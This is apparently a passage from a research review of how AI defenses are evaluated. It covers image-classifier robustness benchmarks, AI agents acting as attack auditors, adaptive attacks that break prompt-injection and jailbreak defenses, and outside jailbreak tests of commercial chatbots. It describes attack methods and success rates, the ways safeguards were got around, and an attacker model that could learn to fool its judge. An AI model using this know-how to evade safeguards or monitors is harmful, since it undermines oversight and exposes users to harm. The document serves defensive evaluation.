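Adversarial training had already survived the 2018 audit. The best-known example is a model that Aleksander Madry and colleagues published that year. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 47.04 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255. AutoAttack lowered this to 44.04 per cent, which RobustBench still listed as the model's best known robust accuracy in April 2026.

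Many later teams claimed to have improved on this model. Among the models tested on CIFAR-10 at the same limit, eight had reported accuracies of 57 per cent or more. Three of them lost less than 5 points under AutoAttack and were in fact better. The other five, which used new variants of adversarial training, fell to between 27 and 37 per cent, well below the earlier model. These five included the two highest reported accuracies, 68.7 and 66.9 per cent. Readers in 2020 therefore had reason to be suspicious of an unusually high figure.

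One team proposed a new error formula for training classifiers and reported 31.4 per cent accuracy with the formula alone and 55.0 per cent with adversarial training added. Under AutoAttack, the first figure fell to zero and the second to 43.5 per cent, about the same as for the 2018 model. All of the combination's protection seems to have come from the adversarial training.

This protection reduces accuracy on unaltered images. The 2018 model labels 87.1 per cent of them correctly, compared with 94.8 per cent for an ordinary classifier on the leaderboard. Under attack, it still gets more than half of the images wrong, so "held up" means only that the published figure was nearly right.

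Certified defenses, which come with a mathematical proof, also held up. The proof sets a minimum for a model's true accuracy under attack, and testing with actual attacks sets a maximum. RobustBench lists a certified CIFAR-10 model with a proven accuracy of at least 32.24 per cent. AutoAttack leaves it at 32.64 per cent, so a stronger attack could lower that by at most 0.4 percentage points. The same team's MNIST model had a reported accuracy under attack of 96.38 per cent, which was overstated, since AutoAttack cut it to 93.96. But no attack can push it below its proven accuracy of 93.32 per cent.

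The certified CIFAR-10 model is much less accurate because of this guarantee. It labels only 44.7 per cent of unaltered images correctly, barely more than the 2018 model does under attack. On the harder photographs, a developer had to choose between a modest guarantee and much higher accuracy without one.

### The leaderboard since 2020

RobustBench ranks classifiers by the lowest robust accuracy that AutoAttack or any other recorded attack has produced, and lists the AutoAttack score beside it. Its organizers exclude some kinds of defense that merely make gradient attacks fail. In April 2026 the top CIFAR-10 model had 73.7 per cent robust accuracy, almost 30 points better than the 2018 model, and 93.7 per cent accuracy on unaltered images. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained it with an additional 300 million synthetic images, 5,000 times as many as CIFAR-10 contains. Their paper,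 *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, still describes the problem as unsolved because ordinary accuracy on the same pictures is close to 100 per cent.

A standard test gives developers a reason to build defenses that do well on that particular test. MeanSparse, a later addition to the top model, suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. With it, the model scored 75.3 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have been a record. An attack using a smooth approximation of the new step, the technique Athalye and colleagues used in 2018, then reduced accuracy to 73.1 per cent, slightly lower than without MeanSparse. SODEF, one of the defenses in the 2022 expert audit, fell from 71.3 per cent to 64.2 when testers also used images altered to fool its underlying classifier.

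Corrections of this size are rare on the leaderboard. Of 98 defended CIFAR-10 models, only four have a best known accuracy more than one point below their AutoAttack score. Most of the others have no lower figure, possibly because nobody has designed an attack for them. Even another untailored attack often did better than AutoAttack. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) describes a program that builds a set of attacks by repeatedly adding whichever one fools the most additional images per unit of computation. The resulting sets lowered the best known accuracy of 29 of the 45 leading RobustBench models tested. AutoAttack scores, like those from any other attack, are therefore upper bounds on a model's true accuracy under attack, though later corrections can be tiny for adversarially trained models. One later attack lowered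 the accuracy of the top model for CIFAR-100, a version of the collection with 100 kinds of object, from 42.67 per cent to 42.66.

Commercial AI models that read images remain easy to fool. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used ordinary PGD on publicly available image models to alter pictures. They then submitted the pictures to commercial systems whose inner workings they could not see, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. In hundreds of attempts to make a system misidentify a person or miss sexual content, success rates ranged from 22 to 100 per cent across six models. They deliberately used techniques about a decade old to show how little an attacker needs.

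### AI agents as auditors

A language model that writes and runs its own code could, in principle, test as many defenses as AutoAttack while tailoring each attack as an expert would. *AutoAdvExBench* measures how close such agents have come to doing this. Each agent receives the code of a published defense, 1,000 images and a limit on how far it may alter them. It succeeds if the classifier is less than half as accurate on the altered images as on the originals.

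In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of 51 real implementations, or 21 per cent. Most of its failures had more to do with old research code than with strong defenses. The agent got 31 of the 51 classifiers running in a usable form and obtained a slope from 22. A one-step attack then worked on 13, and a many-step attack on 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an early version of the TensorFlow programming library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. Agents did much better on 24 defenses that researchers had rewritten as clean teaching exercises, with a top score of 75 per cent.

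By July 2025, the published version of *AutoAdvExBench* reported success rates against real defenses of 30 per cent for Claude Opus 4 and 37 per cent for a combination of agents. On the teaching exercises, the rates were 79 and 87 per cent.

These percentages measure the agents' skill, not the share of claims that were false. One adversarially trained model in Croce and Hein's sample has 86.1 per cent accuracy on unaltered images and 41.5 per cent under AutoAttack. That drop would count as a success for an agent, even though the model's designers had overstated its robustness by less than 5 points. A perfect agent would score below 100 per cent if the benchmark included models as robust as the current leaders. The benchmark's designers also warn that they may have simplified some defenses or chosen poor settings for them, so an agent's success does not definitively show that the published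 defense is broken.

The 37 per cent figure is more than a year old, and agents have since done well at attacking defenses for language models. *Locks Tested Without Burglars* describes coding assistants that read the code of three prompt injection defenses and devised attacks tailored to them, raising attack success rates by up to 50 to 60 per cent. In *Claudini* (2026), agents repeatedly rewrote and tested attack programs until they outperformed more than 30 earlier methods. The best program succeeded every time against a model trained to resist prompt injection, while the best earlier automated method succeeded 82 per cent of the time. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known techniques, and the agents did much worse without a library of them. This need not hinder an auditor, since experts broke most of the 2020 image defenses with familiar tools.

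*GPT-Red* (2026) describes an agent trained specifically to attack other models. The agent found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. It was built to generate training data that makes later models more robust.

Papers that re-evaluate earlier defenses have been far rarer than papers that propose new ones, but automated audits could greatly increase the number of claims checked. The agents in the March 2025 tests cost $0.51 to $3.74 per defense. A shortage of working code would still limit such audits, since *AutoAdvExBench* reports that most of the published code it tried could not be made to run within a few hours.

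Surviving an agent's attack would be weak evidence that a defense works, at least at the 2025 success rates. Suppose an agent breaks 37 per cent of the defenses that can be broken and never wrongly reports a break. A breakable defense then has a 63 per cent chance of surviving, so the odds that a surviving defense is breakable are 0.63 times what they were before the test. Odds of four to one would fall only to about 2.5 to one.

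## Adaptive tests of published defenses for language models

Language models have no standard attack as dependable as AutoAttack. Automated attacks on them are slow, need a lot of compute and are hard to tune, and skilled people often do better by trial and error. Nasr and colleagues therefore used both programs and people to test twelve defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. They released their results in October 2025 and published them at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. Most of these specialists worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and some worked outside the industry.

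### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The defenses take four approaches:

- Three change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any outside material, and RPO adds an instruction that its designers optimized to block jailbreaks.
- Three train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injections.
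- Four add a separate classifier to catch malicious text. These are PIGuard, Meta's PromptGuard, a detector from the company Protect AI, and Google's commercial filter Model Armor.
- Two rely on something the attacker is not supposed to know. Data Sentinel checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key after reading suspect text. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the material it read.

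For each defense, the auditors chose the attacks they thought most likely to work. RPO was the only defense they tested with a gradient attack. Their reinforcement-learning attack trains one model to attack another. The attacking model proposes a text, receives the response and a score, and revises the text over five rounds. It repeats this in 32 separate sessions, and training reinforces whatever scored best.

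The search attack keeps a pool of past attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites some of them, and a second model scores how close each new version came to success. The search stops after 800 queries if none has succeeded. The fourth attacker was a group of more than 500 people who competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

The reinforcement learning attack succeeded in 98 per cent of cases against RPO, compared with 96 per cent for the gradient attack. It succeeded in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also evaded Data Sentinel every time, although Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

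The auditors tested the other eight defenses in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an AI agent handles tasks such as email, travel bookings and chat messages. The attacker succeeds if the agent carries out the planted instruction. The table compares AgentDojo's built-in static attack, which uses one fixed template, with the search attack on three underlying models. One of these models, MetaSecAlign, is itself one of the twelve defenses, so its result is in the first row.

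| Added defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static (%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search (%) | MetaSecAlign, static (%) | MetaSecAlign, search (%) | GPT-5 Mini, search (%) | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 100 | 5 | 96 | 75 | 74 |
| Spotlighting | 28 | 99 | 1 | 99 | 47 | 75 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21 | 95 | 4 | 99 | 69 | 73 |
| Protect AI | 15 | 90 | 6 | 94 | 81 | 39 |
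| PromptGuard | 26 | 94 | 4 | 95 | 75 | 72 |
| Model Armor | 28 | 90 | 4 | 82 | 56 | 59 |
| PIGuard | 0 | 71 | 0 | 64 | 49 | 39 |
| MELON | 0 | 89 | 0 | 84 | 71 | 58 |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense.

### How much the defenses added

MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2 per cent success rate for the static attack, and the search raised this to 96 per cent. Against Spotlighting, the success rate rose from 1 per cent to 99. These are the audit's most dramatic results, but Spotlighting contributed little to the 1 per cent figure, which comes from tests on MetaSecAlign, a model that resisted 95 per cent of static attacks on its own. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the static attack's success rate only from 30 per cent to 28.

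The filters Model Armor, from Google, and PromptGuard, from Meta, did no better on Gemini. The static attack succeeded 28 per cent of the time with Model Armor in place and 26 per cent with PromptGuard, so these filters stopped little in AgentDojo even without an adaptive attack.

PIGuard and MELON are clearer examples of defenses that did well only against static attacks. Both stopped every static attack on Gemini, but the search succeeded 71 per cent of the time against PIGuard and 89 per cent against MELON. Keeping MELON's design secret gave little protection, since on a fourth model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76 per cent of the time when the attacker didn't know the design and 95 per cent when the attacker did.

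The fairest way to judge a defense is to run the same adaptive attack with and without it. On Gemini, the seven added defenses cut the search attack's success rate from 100 per cent to between 71 and 99. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting cut it from 75 per cent to 47, while with Protect AI's detector it was slightly higher, at 81. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses offer no more robustness than an undefended model, which doesn't fit the Spotlighting result on GPT-5 Mini. Chance may explain some of the difference, since they ran the search once per scenario and say that its results vary a lot between runs.

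The number of broken defenses therefore depends on the underlying model. If a defense counts as broken when the search succeeds in more than half of the scenarios, all seven are broken on Gemini but only five on GPT-5 Mini.

PIGuard resisted attacks best on Gemini, but with it in place the agent completed only 39 per cent of its ordinary tasks, compared with 74 per cent without it. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion by the same amount and gave less protection. Both filters block a lot of harmless text, and the auditors say it is unclear whether any of their robustness would remain if they were tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

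### People against the search program

The human competition and the search had 29 scenarios in common. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. This comparison favors the people, since up to several hundred of them could try each scenario and the search had a single run. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75 per cent, and the other two did worse than the search.

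Most individual submissions failed, however. In the scenario that tested MELON on one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11.1 per cent of submissions succeeded without the defense and 0.4 per cent with it. The competitors still produced 69 successful injections against MELON across all the models, so a defense can stop nearly every casual attempt and still fail against a large group that keeps trying.

The submission rates are a poor measure of how well the other defenses work. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 9.3 per cent of the time without PromptGuard and 23.8 per cent of the time with it. A filter is unlikely to help an attacker, so the increase probably reflects who took part and how they used their attempts.

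### Learning from failed attempts

An earlier academic test produced similar results with simpler models. In *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025) built eight common kinds of defense against prompt injection and attacked each with a method adapted to it. The attacks broke all eight defenses, with success rates above 50 per cent.

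The tests used two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. The Vicuna agent obeyed 56 per cent of plain injections without a defense, so a success rate above 50 per cent is not surprising for that agent. The Llama results are more informative. Injections that would directly harm the user worked 14 per cent of the time on the undefended agent and 5 per cent on average with a defense. Once adapted to the defenses, they worked 87 per cent of the time.

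Zhan and colleagues also measured how much adaptation contributed. One defense they tested rejects text that looks like gibberish, which many automated attacks produce. On Vicuna, an automated attack not adapted to this filter succeeded 24 per cent of the time, while one designed to produce readable text succeeded 76 per cent of the time. Zhan and colleagues had full access to the models and defenses, tested only 100 cases, and did not try combining defenses. Their eight defenses overlap with the twelve in the later audit, since both sets include Protect AI's detector and a version of Prompt Sandwiching.

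Adaptive attackers usually get more attempts than static ones, so their higher success rates could come from the extra attempts alone. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) separates the effect of adapting from the effect of trying more often. In its benchmark, presented at ICML 2026, one language model attacks another in 21 scenarios, such as extracting a password or getting a bad paper accepted. The attacker receives each response and can change its approach, while the defender starts afresh every round.

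In the first round, no attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and 1 per cent succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over 15 rounds, the success rates rose to 7.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.5 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 16.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they were still rising at the end. In a separate experiment on three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but no memory of them won none.

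This benchmark mainly tests models, but it includes one simple prompting defense. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the defender to trust its original task over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41 per cent to 26 per cent. It fell to zero in two scenarios that involved forged authority and did not change in the password scenario.

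### Budgets, access and scoring

Real attackers may not have the time, money and access that these auditors had. Nasr and colleagues justify their large budget of 800 queries by the standards of cryptography, but an attacker with a fraction of that budget would have had most of the same successes. When the search succeeded against undefended Gemini, it typically needed 13 queries. With Spotlighting it needed 14, and with PIGuard, the most resistant defense, 46. On GPT-5 Mini, the typical number ranged from 38 to 110, depending on the defense.

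The objection about access is stronger. The search had access to everything the agent wrote and did, and to the filter's confidence score when there was a filter. Someone who hides an instruction in a hotel review would see neither. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) models this weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defense is present or what the user will ask. The attacker learns only how many times each version of the text worked, and gets six rounds of revision.

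On GPT-4o-mini, this attacker raised the success rate against PIGuard from zero to 28 per cent. Without any defense, the attacker succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time, so PIGuard still stopped nearly half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Against DataFilter, which tries to remove injected instructions from what the agent reads, the rate rose from 12.6 to 33.4 per cent. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate against PIGuard reached only 4.6 per cent. PIGuard's perfect static score overstated its protection even against a weak attacker, but the stronger attacker in the 2025 audit broke the defense.

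How many attacks a filter misses also depends on the user's request. Ma and colleagues found that the PIGuard filter let through 17 per cent of attacks when the user had specified exactly what to do, and 54 per cent when the user had told the agent to follow whatever a document said. In the second case, an attacker can write an injection that looks like ordinary data, so the filter has little to detect.

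Attackers who can't query the target do much worse. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that attacks developed on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. Even an attack that queried GPT-5 directly succeeded only about 5 per cent of the time.

But attackers with a realistic budget can mount stronger attacks each year. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Google DeepMind in which teams of AI agents share notes as they look for injections. Successful attacks from a public human competition now work less than 1 per cent of the time on recent Gemini models. The agent teams still found injections that worked, and every model they targeted became less resistant as the attacking agents became more capable. The attackers' job was easier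 because the testers switched off the protections outside the Gemini models, and because the injected actions were mostly harmless, which gave a model less reason to refuse them.

Errors in scoring could also inflate these results. This is a small worry in AgentDojo, because a program checks whether the agent sent the email or made the booking. The jailbreak tests of RPO and Circuit Breakers depend on a model that judges whether an answer is harmful, and the reinforcement-learning attacker was rewarded partly for that judge's verdict. It could therefore learn to fool the judge instead of breaking the defense. Similarly, the attacker in the StruQ test raised its score by repeating a phrase many times, which isn't evidence that the defense failed. Nasr and colleagues checked all the successful attacks by hand to exclude such cases.

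*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports large gaps between static and adaptive results for several defenses. It measures static success on 420 cases but adaptive success on 40 cases chosen because they were vulnerable, so some of the gap must come from how the cases were chosen.

### Rules enforced outside the model

Nasr and colleagues, like the image auditors in 2020, chose their defenses for variety, so neither result is a failure rate for all defenses. They also skipped a class of defenses in which ordinary software limits what an agent can do, even if the model has been tricked. The best-known example is CaMeL. It plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any outside material. It then labels each piece of data with its source, and a program checks the labels before any important action.

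The auditors left CaMeL out because injected text can't change a plan that already exists, so their attacks were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Five of the auditors had also helped to create CaMeL. Their reason is sound, but the omission makes defenses look worse in the audit than in the field as a whole.

Later tests suggest that this class does hold up better. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL the most effective of their ten defenses. Their attack succeeded 7.7 per cent of the time on GPT-4o-mini against Progent, which checks each action against a list of permissions. The attack did best where a defense of this class still relied on a model's judgment. One such defense, DRIFT, asks a language model whether an instruction conflicts with the user's task, and adapting the attack raised the success rate against it from 2.6 per cent to 6.4. ROPE, another defense of this class,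 also held up, but four of its five authors worked on *AutoDojo*, so that result is self-reported.

Progent has a similar weak point. A fixed program enforces its permissions, but a language model writes them and can loosen them as the agent works. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tests Progent with an adaptive attack written to persuade that model to allow a malicious action. The static attack succeeded 25.8 per cent of the time without Progent and 4.2 per cent with it. The adaptive attack succeeded 2.6 per cent of the time.

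This is weak evidence that Progent is robust. As in the image audits, a tailored attack that does worse than a general one is probably flawed. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that disguising the malicious action as routine also made the agent less likely to perform it. They tested only one handwritten attack on one small model, and they work for a company that builds products on the same principle.

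The protection also depends on how closely an implementation follows the design. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that run commands on a computer, adapted Progent and a simplified version of CaMeL to that setting and found that neither measurably improved security. The paper limits this finding to its own adaptations.

Strict limits on actions also prevent useful ones. On four of the five models in the *AutoDojo* tests, CaMeL reduced the number of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defense did. With Progent, the small agent in the test by Narisetty and colleagues completed 27 per cent of its tasks under attack, down from 45. Some requests, such as "add any meetings in this email to my calendar", require the agent to act on what it reads, and a plan fixed in advance can't handle them. Limits on actions also don't help when the harm is in the text itself, as when a planted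 instruction makes an agent write a misleading summary. CaMeL's designers say they did not try to prevent this, and they demonstrated two ways private information could still leak from their system.

Output filtering is a simpler rule of the same kind. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, hid three secrets in a model's instructions and had an attacking model try to extract them. Defenses that relied on the prompt or screened the user's input all gave way, after between 39 and 277 rounds of ten attacks each. One of them had leaked only a fragment of its instructions in the first 25 rounds, so a short test would have passed it. The output filter, which blocks any response that contains part of the hidden instructions, had no leaks in a reported 15,000 attacks. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000, which would make 30,000.)

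This task was very narrow, because the filter only had to recognize a few strings of text and had the complete list. The scoring program looked for almost the same strings, so the filter had already blocked nearly anything the scoring program would have counted as a leak. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that both programs would have missed a secret that the model spelled out letter by letter or put into code. They also saw attackers learn about secrets from changes in the model's refusals, without the secret ever appearing.

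The result is evidence that a fixed rule can reliably stop a model from repeating a known password word for word. It doesn't extend to dangerous advice, which a model can phrase in many different ways, or to harmful actions. Deep and colleagues mostly work for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and their paper recommends the company's product.

### How defense authors have responded

Some of the people who built these defenses helped break them. Chawin Sitawarin, who co-wrote StruQ, ran the search attacks in the 2025 audit. Sander Schulhoff, whose description of Prompt Sandwiching the audit cites, helped organize the human competition. Two of PIGuard's four authors worked on *AutoDojo*, which found that PIGuard's perfect static score did not last. They have in effect accepted the criticism, and their involvement makes it less likely that the testers misunderstood the defenses.

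Other developers have adopted the auditors' methods. *AttriGuard* (2026) introduces a defense that tries to work out whether the user's request or outside material caused each of an agent's actions. Its designers adapted the search attack from the 2025 audit and ran it on 61 cases, with a limit of 200 queries each. They report that few attacks succeeded, and that raising the limit to 500 made the attack more effective against older defenses but not against theirs. This test is much better than a static one, but the results are still self-reported. The designers also gave the defense a wider safety margin for this test, so the results may not hold at other settings.

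A third response is to claim less. *RAISED* (2026) presents a way of training agents to resist prompt injection, and claims only that it works against static attacks. The paper also tried PISmith, an adaptive attack, using the published code. For most combinations of model and defense, the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper could have reported this as a perfect result, but left it out of its evidence, stating that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness".

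Developers who want a harder test may struggle to find one. Kurakin and colleagues say that most groups that build adaptive attackers keep the code or the trained models private for fear of misuse. They tried Siren, which they describe as the only reproducible open-source attacker, and it rarely succeeded even against older models. Ma and colleagues have since made *AutoDojo* public, but its six rounds of revision are a far weaker test than the 800-query search.

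## Outside tests of deployed AI systems

A commercial chatbot usually has several defenses. Its developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests, filters both users' messages and the model's replies, and may suspend users who keep asking for forbidden help. Outside testers of the finished product face all these defenses together, much as a real attacker would. They have usually gotten past the defenses of the best-known chatbots, though it took minutes on some systems and hours on others.

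### The UK AI Security Institute's record

The British government established its AI Security Institute in 2023 to test advanced AI systems. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes two years of this work, on models released up to October 2025. In partnership with leading AI companies, the institute's staff pose as attackers and look for universal jailbreaks. They found one for every system they tested. The jailbroken systems' answers to forbidden questions were about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The institute has studied more than 30 systems but does not say how many it tried to jailbreak.

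The institute's best-known result compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and exploit a publicly known weakness in the first. Breaking the second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute describes this as a 40-fold difference in expert effort.

The comparison covers only two models, which the institute does not name, and only requests related to biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended areas. A different pair could have given a very different ratio. Even among recent models, the institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some, while others took specialists many hours to break. The same model was often much easier to break on requests outside biology, and some models answered some malicious requests without a jailbreak. Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, are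 especially hard to protect because a user can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any filters.

A developer can't assume that a more capable model is harder to fool. The institute compared models' scores on a standard test of ability with how well they resisted attackers in a public competition, and ability accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. It concluded that safeguards depend mostly on how much effort the developer puts into them.

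In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported an automated way to find universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems. Most of its red team's other posts that year are about models that misbehave without any attacker and the monitors companies use to catch them. In a November 2026 case study, the institute found that tests of these monitors can also mislead, because the testers' choice of attack strategy could undermine a claim that a monitor was reliable.

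### FAR.AI's leaderboard

The institute seldom names the models it compares, but FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, does. In its announcement of July 29, 2026, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the group complained that companies describe their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a new model with the previous one. Such a comparison can show that a model has improved, but not whether it is secure or how it compares with a competitor's.

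In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on the flagship models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They built the attacks from 67 techniques, most adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. A program combined techniques at random to make 1,000 attacks, and an experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to test them, chose the combinations for another 500.

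The harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the testers used three rounds. In each domain, they first tried each attack on eight requests and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests, with the same cutoff. They then tried the attacks that passed both rounds on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted any that worked on at least 54 (75 per cent) as a universal jailbreak.

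| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding a first one, by domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 (none found in biology) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 (none found in biology) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | More than $14,200, if one exists |
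| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | More than $14,200, if one exists |

A language model graded the answers, and FAR.AI's staff checked a sample of 600 by hand. The model had missed 24 per cent of the real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the other answers, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Missed jailbreaks are unlikely to explain the zeros, because the sample included 200 randomly chosen attacks on two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and the reviewers counted none of these as successful in their final labels.

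A more serious limitation is that the test was static. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adjust to a model's replies, because such searches are expensive to repeat for each model. This excluded automated methods like those the UK institute reported in February. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test. The prompt injection filter PIGuard also had a perfect static score before an adaptive search broke it. The zeros for Claude and GPT are therefore good evidence that they resist attackers who recombine known tricks, but weak evidence that they resist more persistent ones.

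The failures of Grok and Gemini are easier to interpret. A model that can be broken by hundreds of combinations of mostly public techniques is weak, whatever a harder test might show. FAR.AI applies this reasoning in its Minimal Standard, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand because competitors' products already do. FAR.AI treats failure as proof that a model is less well protected than the best available products, but does not treat a pass as proof that it is secure.

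FAR.AI had tested Grok 4.3, the previous version, about two weeks earlier. Attacks chosen by experts produced ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also tested in the earlier round, had none in any domain. The July results apply only to the versions tested, and FAR.AI promised to add new models as companies release them.

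### What the dollar figures mean

The most quoted figures, $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are average costs per universal jailbreak. FAR.AI divided what it spent running random attacks against each model by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. The averages imply total spending of about $3,700 for Grok's 63 jailbreaks and $5,000 for Gemini's 18.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be variations on a single idea. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated the cost of finding the first. They assumed an attacker who draws combinations at random, tries each on eight requests, and confirms the promising ones on about a hundred. The expected cost is roughly the price of one request, times the requests spent on each combination, times the number of combinations tried before one works. They raise the estimate when the successful attacks closely resemble one another,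 because the attacker then has fewer distinct attacks to find.

By this estimate, a first jailbreak for Gemini costs $307 to $581, depending on the domain. Independent testers can also overstate their results, as FAR.AI did in its announcement. It said Gemini "broke for under $300", which is true only of the average. It also described a $58 attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every domain, although the technical report records no universal jailbreak in biology on any of the four models.

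The estimates depend heavily on what the attacker is assumed to do. An attacker who skips the eight-request screening would spend $719 to $954 to break Grok in the domains where it failed, and $1,900 to $6,200 to break Gemini. When Timm and colleagues varied this and several other assumptions, Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

The $14,200 for the other two models is instead a statistical lower bound. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 would work. An attacker drawing from the same pool should then expect to try at least about 330 attacks before finding one that works, and FAR.AI converted that number of attempts into dollars. The bound depends on how many attacks FAR.AI tried, so twice as many failures would have roughly doubled it with no change to the models. It is also the same for both models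 in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology, so it can't be used to rank them.

FAR.AI's headline gap of "over a hundredfold" comes from comparing the $58 average with this lower bound. Comparing the estimated costs of a first jailbreak is fairer. By that measure, Claude and GPT cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as Gemini. The gap is still very large, but it applies only to attackers who use FAR.AI's method.

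### Four covert tests by the US Government Accountability Office

In spring 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, using them as an ordinary customer would. Investigators asked two of the platforms for help with a bomb attack meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. GAO reported the tests in *Artificial Intelligence*, released on November 18, 2026.

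All four platforms produced information that GAO judged feasible, each in less than 12 hours. Each platform's safeguards refused a request, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but the investigators got around them with what GAO calls common techniques. The information already existed, but GAO was concerned that a chatbot could assemble it within hours into a workable plan that would otherwise take weeks or months to put together.

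According to Brinsa (2026) in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report, the investigators posed as ordinary people with little knowledge of AI. They first tried prewritten prompts from government, nonprofit and academic sources, which failed on all four platforms. They succeeded only when they improvised follow-ups to each chatbot's answers. A test using only the prewritten prompts would have passed every platform.

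GAO then checked the results more closely than most jailbreak studies do. Its investigators consulted a bomb squad commander and an official from an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations, and looked into whether buying the materials would trigger a report to the authorities. They built nothing, and GAO acknowledges that it could not verify every step. By "viable" it meant that a person could probably carry out a plan based on the information, not that the attack would succeed.

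There were only four tests, one for each platform. They show that a determined person could get this kind of help from each product, but not how often an ordinary user would succeed or how long that would usually take. The results also can't be used to rank the products. GAO randomly assigned each platform to one of the two scenarios, as Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026) explains, and labeled the results A to D without naming the platform behind each. The companies have also changed their products since the spring.

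GAO's results and the leaderboard, where Claude and GPT withstood every attack, can both be right because the tests differed. GAO's investigators reacted to each answer, while FAR.AI's attacks did not. The investigators also needed only one usable plan, whereas FAR.AI required an attack to work on at least 54 of 72 requests. A physical attack on the grid falls outside the leaderboard's five domains, and companies may guard that subject less closely. The two tests probably also used different product versions.

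According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found three that fell short of its current policy. That is under 1 per cent of responses, but ChatGPT failed the only test it was given.

### When every system yields

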